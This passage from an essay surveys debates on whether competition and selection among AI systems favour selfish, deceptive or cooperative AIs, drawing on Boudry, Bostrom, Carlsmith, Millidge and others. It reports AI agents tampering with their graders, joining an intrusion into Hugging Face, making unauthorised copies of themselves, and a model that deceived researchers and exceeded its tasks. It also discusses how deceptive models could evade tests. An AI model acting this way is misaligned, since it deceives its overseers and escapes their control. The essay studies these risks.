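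Boudry responded with a commentary in PNAS in July 2026. In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry argues that selection by many people is still selective breeding. Thousands of people with different tastes bred the different kinds of dog, and such variety makes it less likely that all AIs will become selfish in the same way. An AI that criminals select for attacks is dangerous because of what the criminals want.

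Boudry is also unconvinced by evidence that AI development is slowly moving towards an ecosystem. One of Müller and colleagues' main examples is the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a language model rewrites a coding agent and the system saves promising versions for further rewriting. Boudry points out that people chose the coding tests that decide which versions survive.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeders can judge complex AIs only by their behaviour, and that behavioural tests are poor at finding rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this copying isn't yet the result of evolution, but say it would allow a move to the ecosystem scenario. They want regulation before the evidence is complete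 because they consider the stakes so high.

In a further response, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry says that breeders have always judged by appearances, since for most of history they knew nothing about genetics. He objects that precaution can also cause harm, as when fear of nuclear power led to more deaths from coal and other fossil fuels. He also denies that language models deceive in the biological sense, because a deployed model's future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone.

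That last claim is doubtful. Developers test a model before they release it and often build later models on the ones that did well, so a model that fools its testers can have more successors than an honest one. This can happen even if the model doesn't care about having successors, just as moths evolved false eyes on their wings without caring about having offspring.

Boudry expects that even if some AIs went feral, the result would be a lasting arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct. But parasites need their hosts, and AIs that could maintain their own computers and power supply would not need people. The April paper's example of cyanobacteria fits this worry better. Cyanobacteria filled the early atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to the organisms already living there, without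 depending on those organisms or intending to harm them.

Both sides support restrictions on self-replicating AIs and disagree mainly about how close the danger is. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) suggests a way to measure this. Regulators would assess five properties of an AI system: whether it can create new instances of itself, whether changes to it persist, how it varies, what selects among the variants, and how much access it has to outside resources. A system with all five could evolve, whatever its present abilities.

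### Models that include people

Soon after Hendrycks's paper appeared, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that it had no explicit model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he asked for one with two assumptions. The first is that people will reproduce and recommend the AIs that please them, at least early on. The second is that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff, and stop investing in AIs that shirk. Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80%, and Cowen thought such an extreme figure needed more than verbal argument.

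Researchers have since built models that include human choices. In Harris's model, people decide how much computing power each AI's descendants get, while the AIs design those descendants. Fitness doesn't have to increase, since an AI may design successors worse than itself. But fitness converges on the highest reachable value if it has an upper bound and every AI has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a "locked" line of copies of itself.

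If fooling human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness, this process selects for deception as well as real ability. An AI with 7 points for ability and 2 for deception gets more computing power than an honest one with 8 for ability. So Cowen's first assumption doesn't guarantee a good outcome, because AIs that evolve to please people may become good at appearing to please them. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective performance on a well-defined task instead of by human judgement.

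An objective test helps only if AIs can't tamper with it. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI that involved roughly 1,200 AI agents. Much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system grading them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

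Lo and Zhao's model shows how selection could favour helpful AIs even when helping otherwise puts them at a disadvantage. Copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so a single failure can disable them all, and they may need people to restore them. If people preferentially restore the copies that have helped them, helping improves a copy's chance of surviving such a failure.

In an example with invented numbers, each self-directed copy becomes 2 copies in nine years out of ten, while each aligned copy becomes 1.6 because it spends resources on helping people. After a shared failure in the tenth year, people restore most of the aligned copies, so 0.8 remain for each one that existed before the failure, compared with only 0.1 for each self-directed copy.

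| Share of copies that are aligned | Growth in a normal year | Growth in the failure year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | ×2 | ×0.1 | ×51 |
| 40% | ×1.84 | ×0.38 | ×92 |
| 100% | ×1.6 | ×0.8 | ×55 |

The mixed lineage wins, although its self-directed copies do better in every normal year. If people restored all copies equally well, at 0.8, the fully self-directed lineage would grow 410-fold and beat the other two.

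Lo and Zhao find that this advantage disappears if people are too bad at telling which AIs have helped them, or if AIs become too good at restoring themselves. Humans also have a limited capacity for restoration, so a growing AI population can leave too little for each AI. Checking AIs takes effort, but everybody may benefit from it, so people have a reason to leave it to others. Even where selection favours some alignment, it may not favour enough for humans to survive.

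Penalties favour real compliance only if they are strong enough to deter self-directed behaviour but not so strong that faking compliance or evading control is more advantageous. Alignment gradually erodes if the restrictions end and nothing else rewards it.

The novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on people. In Lo and Zhao's model, this holds only while the machines need people's help and people direct that help well. This complicates any argument that selection leads to a particular long-run outcome, because the outcome that selection favours can change before the population reaches it. Selection could favour helpful AIs this decade and self-directed ones later, once AIs need less help.

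### Two company decisions

If developers are breeders, they should sometimes reject a capable model because it is hard to control. OpenAI did so in September 2026. The company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be a major improvement, especially on tasks without human assistance.

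Here the company did the selecting, and it shelved a commercially attractive model because of traits that affect control. That counts against the comparison with cows and maize, since it shows a developer selecting for controllability as well as ability. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. If OpenAI made it by retraining the shelved model, the company changed a lineage instead of ending it, and that change belongs to the mutation term in the Price equation.

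But a developer can reject only the models whose faults it finds. Suppose 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and tests catch 16 of them. Of the 84 models that pass, 4 are deceptive, so the share falls from 20% to just under 5%, but those tests can't catch the four that remain. If developers build the next generation on the models that passed, skill at evading tests may spread.

Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause may show pressure on the breeder. A unilateral commitment binds a company even if its rivals carry on, so it is a greater disadvantage when rivals are close behind. The Next Web mentioned the decision in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), because the statement's organisers had cited it against the company. If competition was the reason for the decision, rivals changed what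 one developer was willing to promise. This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's case, because a company without a commitment to pause can still reject individual models that fail its tests.

Selection can act on companies as well as on models. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) includes consumers and regulators among those who influence which models people use, copy or ban. If strict developers start with half the market and grow more slowly than lax ones, by 0.1 a year in the two-type model, their share falls to 12% after twenty years, even if no customer wants a selfish AI. If customers or regulators favour reliable models enough to reverse that difference, the strict developers' share rises to 88% instead. Boudry expects something like the second result, and cites Will Rinehart's argument that companies are racing to make their models better aligned.

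Both decisions belong to the breeder scenario as Müller and colleagues define it, since people made them and no AI reproduced on its own. OpenAI could shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because it had not yet released the model. A developer that has published a model's weights can't withdraw every copy, so anyone with a copy can decide what to make from it.

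## The view that competition removes what people value

Suppose everyone who has a copy of an AI makes it honest and obedient. People could still lose much of what they care about, because obedient AIs would work for owners who compete with each other. Imagine two law firms whose partners all like to take August off. Each firm has an AI that does exactly what the partners want, and each AI correctly advises that a firm that closes in August will lose clients to a rival that stays open. Both firms therefore stay open, and the partners give up their holiday without either firm gaining clients.

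No AI in this story deceives anyone or wants power, so better alignment would not bring August back. The same pressure could next end the firms' free work for poor clients, and then their long lunches. Several writers have argued that if competition goes on long enough, it will remove everything people value that doesn't help them compete.

### How competition could remove value

The blogger Scott Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, describes what he calls multipolar traps, in which competitors can get ahead by sacrificing something they value. Those who make the sacrifice prosper, and the others have to copy them or drop out. Eventually the remaining competitors are level again, but they have all lost something they valued.

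In one of his cases, 100 fish farms share a lake, and each makes $1,000 a month when the water is clean. A filter costs $300 a month to run, and the waste from each unfiltered farm costs every farm $10 a month. If all the farms run filters, each makes $700. An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $10, whatever the other owners do, so every owner has a reason to switch it off. If they all do, each farm makes nothing.

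Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such traps, and that technology will weaken all three. For example, a company can't make its staff work all night every night, because people need sleep, but it can run an AI around the clock.

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* objects that Alexander seems to assume people are entirely selfish, and suggests that niceness can win if they are only 95% selfish. On the lake, that might mean an owner gives other farms' losses 5% of the weight they give their own farm's losses. Switching off a filter costs the other 99 farms $990 in total, which this owner would count as about $50. That is much less than the $290 the owner gains, so this much kindness would not save the lake, though it might be enough where the gain from defecting is smaller.

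*Moloch*, by a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes the different objection that optimising for one thing need not eliminate everything else. The outcome depends on whether winning takes one quality or several. If politicians can win elections on appearance alone, competition may drive out substance, but if they need some of both, some substance will survive. The objection shows that some values can survive competition, but it gives no reason to expect that winning will always require the ones people care about most.

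Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how competition could eliminate consciousness. In one scenario, people run their minds as software, called uploads, and make many copies. An upload finds it cheaper to hire an arithmetic module than to do its own accounts. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words and an executive module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves lose ground to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich, technologically advanced society of modules in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from the wealth.

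In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work. Humour, dancing and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help future minds do so. He doubts that such activities would survive as a way of showing off, as the peacock's tail has, because advanced minds could have an auditor inspect their abilities directly. Lenders today similarly rely more on bank statements than on expensive watches.

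Bostrom distinguishes two ways minds like ours could lose. They could lose their resources and die out, or they could survive, and even grow richer, while their share of the world's wealth shrinks towards zero. Suppose that minds that value leisure start with 99% of all wealth and increase it by 2% a year, while minds that only work increase theirs by 3%. After 500 years the leisured minds are about 20,000 times as rich, but they hold only 43% of the total. Bostrom regards the second outcome as a disaster too, because most of the resources that could have supported worthwhile lives go to something else. Someone who cares mainly that the leisured minds live well might disagree.

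Bostrom doesn't predict either scenario. He says there is no strong reason to think that evolution leads to either one by default, or that it doesn't. He argues that evolution's record of producing better forms of life doesn't justify confidence that it will continue to do so.

Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) applies selection to space settlement. His colonists send out small craft that land near a star, build a colony and launch more craft. Nobody can enforce property rights in unclaimed stars, so each one goes to whoever arrives first. After many generations, the colonists at the frontier are those whose ancestors put the most into moving on, regardless of what the first colonists wanted. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists who fell behind but kept their ancestors' preferences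 would hurry to catch up instead of building a lasting civilisation.

This result requires that colonists' values vary or mutate, that colonies act independently, and that selection has enough time to work. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so they go through many generations. Crossing 100,000 light years in hops of 10 light years takes 10,000 generations, while hops of 10,000 light years take only 10, which gives selection far less opportunity to change what the colonists want. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, also says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

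### An evolutionary future and how to prevent one

All of these would be evolutionary futures, Assadi's term for futures that competition produces and almost no one would have chosen. The relevant choice is the one the most powerful actors would have made before the competition began. A compromise they could all have accepted counts as chosen, even if it fully satisfies none of them. Elections and markets that people set up on purpose don't count as evolutionary. The definition leaves open whether the outcome is bad.

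Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produced more food from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers had larger populations and tended to win territorial fights with hunter-gatherers, who had to move, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than hunter-gatherers, and Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody made the decision. Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across the world, so they could not have collectively refused to farm.

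The spread of farming shows that competition can transform nearly everyone's lives against their interests, though farming took thousands of years to displace foraging. The Industrial Revolution later transformed farming societies, so the outcome was not a permanent equilibrium. Assadi thinks a lasting equilibrium becomes more likely if technology eventually stops changing.

Bostrom argued that only a singleton could prevent this kind of outcome. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a superintelligent machine. It could, for example, tax the outsourcing of mental work and subsidise conscious minds. If only one country did so, less scrupulous rivals would outgrow it, and selection would continue between countries.

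Assadi is less strict, and describes three conditions that could each be enough:

- **World government.** A government with a monopoly on force could ban practices that give an advantage but do harm in the long run. It would also have to last. One that broke up after a million years would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable.
- **Strong multilateral coordination.** Separate powers could agree to hold back and enforce the agreement themselves. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. No outside authority enforced the system.
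- **Strong defensive advantage.** If attack is hard enough, a group can ignore its competitors without losing its territory. Hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life partly because farmers couldn't reach them by sea.

Advanced technology might help rivals coordinate. They could jointly build robots to enforce a treaty instead of relying on each other's promises, but they would have to trust the robots. Assadi describes a 2015 programming contest in which entrants wrote nuclear warhead inspection software that looked legitimate to expert readers but contained a hidden fault. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

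If an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing, its probability can't be lower than the probability that they are all missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Suppose each condition has a 50% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones fail. The lower bound is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. The true figure could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. These figures assume that humanity survives and stays in charge. A 20% chance that people go extinct or that uncontrolled AIs seize power first would lower the bound to 10%.

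Assadi concludes that dismissing an evolutionary future requires some very confident beliefs, but the confidence required is slightly lower than that suggests. Someone who is 79% confident in each condition, given that the earlier ones fail, gets a bound below 1%. Still, it is hard to be that confident about the later conditions, because whatever prevented a world government might also make treaties difficult. If the chance of strong coordination without a world government is only 30%, and the other two chances stay at 50%, the bound rises to 17.5%.

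The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are missing. Even then, competition might be too slow to matter, or might favour things people would have chosen anyway. Assadi notes that technology now changes too fast for selection to settle on the best institutions for any one level of technology. If an evolutionary future were only 60% likely with all three conditions missing, the 12.5% estimate would fall to 7.5%.

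### Human workers and human values

In 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated several worries that people in this debate often mix together. He asked whether goodness can compete with power in the very long run, and he assumed that a good future needs powerful agents who care about making it good.

Carlsmith is sure humans can't compete as workers in the long run. He expects advanced AI to do almost every job better and more cheaply than a biological human, and he doesn't think a lasting taste for human priests and poets would change this overall. Keeping human labour important forever would require severe limits on competition, which he does not favour.

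Even if people can't compete as workers, their values might still be competitive. Carlsmith distinguishes the labour, the values that direct it and the things people value. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' concern directs it, and the children are what the parents value. The children don't need to be good at guarding. In the same way, AIs could earn money and provide defence for people who are bad at both. Carlsmith finds this idea strange and suspects that values and abilities don't separate so cleanly, but he uses it to ask what problems would remain if they did.

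Good values might be a handicap in competition partly because of what AI researchers call an alignment tax, the extra burden of making an AI pursue its owner's aims. Even if research eliminated that burden, some values would still be a handicap because of what they require. For example, an AI that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies, even if the refusal was easy to build in.

Carlsmith then separates two kinds of harmful competition. In negative-sum competition, everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. Examples include the fish farms and an arms race in which both sides would prefer smaller arsenals and more money for other things. Agreements can solve these problems in principle, because every participant would gain. Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier.

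The harder problem is competition that puts good values at a disadvantage even without this kind of waste. Every fish farmer benefits from an agreement to keep using filters, but the agreement wouldn't interest someone who wanted the lake to be dirty. Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay doesn't distinguish the two problems clearly enough.

### Copying a rival's strategy

Whether good values are at an inherent disadvantage depends on whether agents who hold them can copy any rival's way of gaining power. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) gave that name to the idea that they can. The phrase comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that an opponent has no winning strategy because the player could have used any such strategy first.

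The case for the assumption rests on symmetry. Suppose ten equally powerful groups each control a tenth of the world's resources, and one of them wants to turn everything into paperclips. The other nine can also use any kind of factory, weapon or alliance that helps that group. The groups differ only in what they ultimately do with their resources, so the paperclip group has no reason to expect more than a tenth of the future.

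According to this argument, competition need not remove people's values, because they can care about something without spending on it now. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth and earn 5% a year. The savers reinvest everything, while the spenders use a tenth of their income for art and holidays, so their wealth grows by only 4.5%. The spenders' share of total wealth falls from 50% to 1% in about 960 years. If they also saved all their income and enjoyed it later, they would keep their half. But they would go without art and holidays for as long as the competition lasted, so delay protects what they value only if the competition ends.

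Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that competition to colonise space would end. Assadi knows of no earlier argument of this kind. Shulman compares "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, with "Locusts", who only want to spread. Eudaimonians can spread as fast as possible first and create happy lives once there is nowhere left to race to. Their probes would need extra instructions, but these might add only a billionth to the stored data and slow the probes by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind.

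In an endless universe, even that tiny difference would eventually decide the race. But the universe is expanding, and colonists can reach only the galaxies within a few billion light years. Shulman therefore replies to the limit argument that the colonists run out of space before they get near the limit. The exact figures are guesses, but the conclusion would hold even if they were wrong by a factor of a million, since the Eudaimonians would then be 10,000 light years behind after travelling 10 billion.

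The Eudaimonians must also keep the same values for billions of years. Shulman points out that computers can compare copies and correct errors, so random mutation would be far rarer than in living things. Bostrom agrees about copying errors, but thinks minds could still change through learning, growth and new combinations of modules. Preventing all such change might require a static society, which he considers undesirable in itself.

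The assumption is harder to defend nearer the present. The computer scientist Wei Dai objected that an AI that defers to its owner may also respect the owner's mistakes, while a rival AI exploits them. The owner might not understand the strategy that needs copying. Christiano replied that people could ask their AI to gain flexible influence for them and keep them in control of it, without choosing the business plan themselves. This approach helps only people who make that request. Christiano also worries that some people won't care about the distant future, or will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

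### Agents that value only growth

Carlsmith's main counterexample to strategy-stealing uses Shulman's locusts, agents that value growing and consuming resources for their own sake. Suppose civilisations A and B are racing to claim 100 galaxies. To travel faster, each can burn 30% of the resources in every galaxy it reaches. If they travel at the same speed, they get 50 galaxies each, but if only A burns resources, A gets 90 and B gets 10. The table shows how many galaxies' worth of resources each has left.

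| | Left for A | Left for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither burns resources | 50 | 50 |
| Only A burns resources | 63 | 10 |
| Both burn resources | 35 | 35 |

Suppose A wants to make paperclips and B wants happy lives. Each is tempted to burn resources, because doing so alone would leave it with 63 instead of 50. If both do so, each has 35. Although they disagree about what to do with a galaxy, both would rather have 50 than 35, so they have good reason to agree to slow down.

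Now suppose A is a locust. B offers to hold back if A does the same. A would still get 50 galaxies under that agreement, but more slowly, and it would value the resources it saved only as more fuel. A wants to burn the resources that B considers wasted, so B can't win A over by pointing out that the race is wasteful. B must either burn resources too and keep 35, or hold back and keep 10.

How much B loses depends on physics. If burning 60% of each galaxy greatly increased speed, B would have to do the same and would end up with 20. If burning hardly helped, B could ignore the locust and keep nearly 50, as Shulman expects. The loss also depends on war. If B can defend its galaxies with few resources, a locust gets only the ones it reaches first. One person who replied to Carlsmith put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80%, and so estimated that ignoring locusts would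 lose roughly 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith is wary of confident claims about wars between galaxies.

Strategy-stealing could also fail for more ordinary reasons. Good agents may refuse to lie, or reject a strategy that involves tyranny or great suffering. They may have to protect fragile human bodies, or spend resources to keep their values from drifting when a rival doesn't. They may also lose time by stopping to think. Some of these handicaps are temporary and matter less in a longer race, since a year's delay is a large part of five years but a tiny part of a billion.

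Carlsmith admits that the locust example is slightly unfair, since he can pick the rival from all possible value systems. Strategy-stealing would escape his criticism completely only if it held against every one of them, which would be surprising. A forecast depends on whether anyone will create locusts or whether they will evolve. Carlsmith suspects that competition gradually pushes agents toward becoming locusts, because an agent that comes to value power for its own sake may compete slightly better than one that values it for some other purpose. But that pressure is weak if the other agents already save as much as they can.

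### How bad it would be, and the cost of stopping it

Carlsmith is not sure that a world of locusts would be worthless, though many writers assume it would be. Locusts that build spaceships and outwit rivals have to be intelligent. If any mind that can model itself and the world is conscious, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness. It might also be as varied as an ecosystem, with new strategies appearing all the time. He is more doubtful that it would contain pleasure, or kindness to the weak, which may bring no advantage. He compares the question to people's disagreement about nature, where some see beauty and others mostly see suffering.

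These doubts weaken the claim that competition would remove everything of value, but they don't make the outcome safe to accept. Carlsmith still considers it plausible that unrestrained competition would be very bad. Assadi argues that competitive success and moral value are different properties, so it would be surprising if they matched perfectly. If the best possible future is vastly better than a fairly good one, even a decent evolutionary future could be a huge loss.

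If agreements can't stop locusts, someone has to prevent people from creating them or keep them weak. That might mean banning certain kinds of mind, or limiting reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. An authority strong enough to enforce such limits could become a tyranny, or end learning and experiment. Assadi shares this fear and cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued that the rulers of a totalitarian world state would have no outside society to show them a better way of life, and could let the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone.

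Carlsmith still thinks that the best futures would need considerable limits on competition, at least against locusts. His argument gives a reason to keep those limits narrow, because the risk of tyranny grows with the number of things an authority controls, and most ordinary rivalry is either harmless or can be settled by agreement. A ban on creating minds that value only growth would leave almost everyone free to do what they already want. But enforcing it could require intrusive inspection, because an ambitious agent and a locust may behave the same way for a very long time.

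### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, starts with existing institutions rather than scenarios about galaxies and uploaded minds. It argues that people could lose control of these institutions through many small steps, even if no AI attempts a takeover.

The 2025 paper "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. People can therefore put pressure on institutions by voting, striking, moving their money or refusing to cooperate. As AI takes over the work, institutions need people less, and each of these forms of pressure weakens.

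A government that raises 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages soon runs short of money if its citizens are too ill or badly educated to work. If it later gets 80% of its revenue from a few AI companies, it loses much less by neglecting its citizens, but it can't afford to lose those companies. Some governments that live on oil revenue already face similar incentives.

Kulveit and colleagues expect losses in one area to cause losses in others. AI companies with more money can buy more political influence and use it to obtain laws that make them richer, while AI-generated media change what voters want. Each step can look reasonable to the people who take it. A minister who lets an AI draft a regulation gets a better draft, and a company that replaces its managers with AI stays in business.

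This version of the argument bears most directly on the AI transition, because it needs neither a new kind of mind nor thousands of years of selection. It also weakens the strategy-stealing defence, because an AI can compete on a person's behalf only while that person owns something it can use to compete. People who live on their wages may have little left once AI does their jobs, however loyal their AI assistants are.

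Institutions serve people partly, but not only, because they need them. Many states pay for the care of severely disabled people who will never work or fight, which shows that laws and sympathy can direct large sums to people with no economic power of their own. It doesn't show how a state would behave if it needed nobody's labour, because these people have relatives and fellow citizens who work, pay taxes and vote. Laws that protected everyone in this way would have to survive a period in which people became steadily less able to defend them. Voters who wanted to secure an income from AI companies would have more power to demand it while the government still depended on their work.

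## The view that selection favours cooperation and patience

Although Hendrycks, Alexander and Bostrom treat competition mainly as a threat to what people value, it also produced people, along with their friendships, sense of fairness and love of play, and it might do something similar among AIs. Another hopeful argument is that people who care about the distant future have a reason to save more than people who don't, so they might eventually own most of the world's wealth.

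### How competition could produce good values

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the case for cooperation in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He considered a future in which a very large number of AIs compete and none dominates. Alexander fears that every AI in such a world would become the same ruthless maximiser of growth. Millidge offered plankton as a counterexample. They compete fiercely for sunlight in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, yet no single super-plankton has replaced all the others.

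One reason is that an organism has limited energy and can't be best at everything. Each new species also creates openings for others, such as species that eat it. A third reason is frequency-dependent selection, in which a type's advantage changes with how common the type is. In the cases Millidge has in mind, a type does well while it is rare and worse as it spreads, because more of its rivals adapt to counter it.

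Suppose a new security AI outgrows its rivals by 0.4 a year when it protects 10% of the world's computers. As it spreads, attackers spend more time studying it, and at 90% it grows more slowly than its rivals by 0.4 a year. If the advantage falls steadily in between, the AI's share settles at 50% from any mixed starting point, and its rivals survive. But an AI that was still ahead at 100% would take over, so this kind of selection preserves variety only if the penalty for being common is large enough. It can also preserve types that people would rather be rid of, such as cheats, who do very well when they are few and their neighbours are trusting.

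Millidge also argues that human values are useful in competition, because a group whose members help one another can beat individuals who fight alone. On this account, affection and friendship hold groups together, while anger and envy lead people to punish cheats and resist anyone who becomes too powerful. Ideas such as honour, justice and liberal democracy serve similar purposes in whole societies. Many other mammals have versions of the same drives, and cooperation has evolved many times, so Millidge thinks a society of AIs might develop something similar.

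People who discussed the talk online questioned how similar it would be. One suggested that evolution could have produced tool-using omnivores whose social instincts differed from ours as much as a crab's leg differs from a mouse's. Both legs work for walking, and very different instincts could likewise work for cooperating.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation can be a strong strategy even for agents that care only about themselves. The standard demonstration uses the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing.

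In a single game, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against another defector. Two players who reason this way get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repeating the game gives them a reason to cooperate, provided that they care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures how much a player values a point in the next round compared with a point now. For a player who discounts the future only because the game might end, δ is the chance of another round. Suppose both players cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Cooperating throughout is worth

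3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ).

Defecting now brings 5 points, followed by 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 1/2 or more. If T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection, the general condition is

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With a 90% chance of another round, cooperating is worth 30 points and defecting 14. With a 25% chance, cooperating is worth 4 and defecting about 5.3. The threshold also depends on how players punish defection. Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, is more forgiving, and with these payoffs it requires a δ of at least 2/3. Below that, a player can gain by alternating between defecting and cooperating.

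Above the threshold, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If two players always defect, neither has a reason to change, however patient they are. A population can therefore have both a cooperative attractor and a hostile one.

### Which conditions AIs would meet

Millidge doesn't expect competition to produce cooperative values everywhere. The main conditions are:

- **Roughly equal power.** No agent is strong enough to ignore all the others together.
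- **Positive-sum dealings.** Agents can gain more by working together than by fighting.
- **Memory and reputation.** Agents meet repeatedly, or can find out how a stranger has treated others.
- **Limited computation.** Agents can't work out the best move in every case, so they rely on general rules such as "don't steal".

Reputation is the condition that AIs seem most likely to meet. They could keep perfect records of past betrayals, share information faster than people can, and perhaps read one another's code for signs of deceit. But a program that has cheated might come back under a new name, so records help only if identities are hard to fake. Reputation already matters for AI systems. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, consistently defected in a game of helping others when they had no gossip. Public gossip made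 cooperation a possible equilibrium.

Positive-sum deals are less certain. People want many different things at different times, which gives them plenty to trade. An AI that wants only paperclips and one that wants only staplers have less to offer each other, although both would still gain by avoiding war.

Of the conditions, more capable AIs are most likely to fail the one on computation. A person who follows the rule against stealing doesn't calculate whether each theft would benefit them, but a powerful AI might do the calculation every time and cooperate only when it expected to benefit. Millidge accepts that such AIs could have something like a civilisation without having values in moral philosophers' sense of the word.

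According to one reply to the talk, an agent doesn't need superintelligence to drop a rule that was once useful. A child who learns to ask a parent for lifts drops the habit soon after it stops being useful. By the same reasoning, an AI that is friendly because friendliness is useful would stop being friendly when it no longer was, whereas an agent that values friendship for its own sake would not. Some evidence suggests that more reasoning weakens cooperation. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), ordinary language models cooperated about as well as people in a game of contributing to a common fund, but reasoning models often failed to sustain cooperation.

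As for equal power, Millidge points out that an AI more powerful than any single rival may still be weaker than all its rivals combined. An AI with 30% of the world's computing power would be in trouble if the owners of the other 70% united against it. But successful cooperation could itself destroy the balance, because AIs that trusted each other could merge. Ancient empires stopped growing partly because generals rebelled and officials kept the taxes, whereas an AI could send a copy of itself instead of a general.

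Millidge thinks this could end in a single dominant mind, which would be an attractor because no outside power could break it up. Its values might still be broad, since AIs would join only if it offered them something they wanted. One commenter suggested that the goals of an AI with 1% of the bargaining power might get 1% of the weight in the merged mind, in which case the goals of anyone with no bargaining power would get none.

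### Cooperation without people

The most serious reply to Millidge is that AIs of similar power could cooperate well with one another and leave people out. Humans have done much the same to other animals. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, puts the number of land animals slaughtered in factory farms at over 70 billion. The companies that run the farms keep contracts and care about their reputations. Another commenter made a similar point about corporations in general, saying that their ability to make agreements is good but that a world containing only corporations would be dead.

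The condition for cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how unequal power causes this. Suppose a powerful AI deals repeatedly with a group of people. With the payoffs above, it gets 1 point a round if relations break down, so it has reason to cooperate if its δ is at least 0.5. If it becomes less dependent on people and gets 2 points a round from conflict, the threshold rises to 0.67. If people can no longer do anything that matters to it, it gets 3 points from conflict, as much as from cooperation. The threshold is then 1, so even a patient AI has reason to cheat unless future dealings are certain.

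Someone defending the talk in the discussion conceded that cooperation may be a large attractor without involving humans. Millidge suggests making as many AIs as possible share human values, so that they would have reason to unite against any that don't, and connecting human brains to AI systems so that people can take part. These proposals could help, but people would have to carry them out while they still had the power, because competition among AIs would not do so automatically.

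### Evolving populations of AI agents

Researchers have begun to test some of these claims with language models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) varied how likely a repeated prisoner's dilemma was to continue. Each main tournament began with ten standard strategies and two language models, with two copies of each, for a total of 24 players. After each round of matches, strategies that scored well gained copies and the others lost them.

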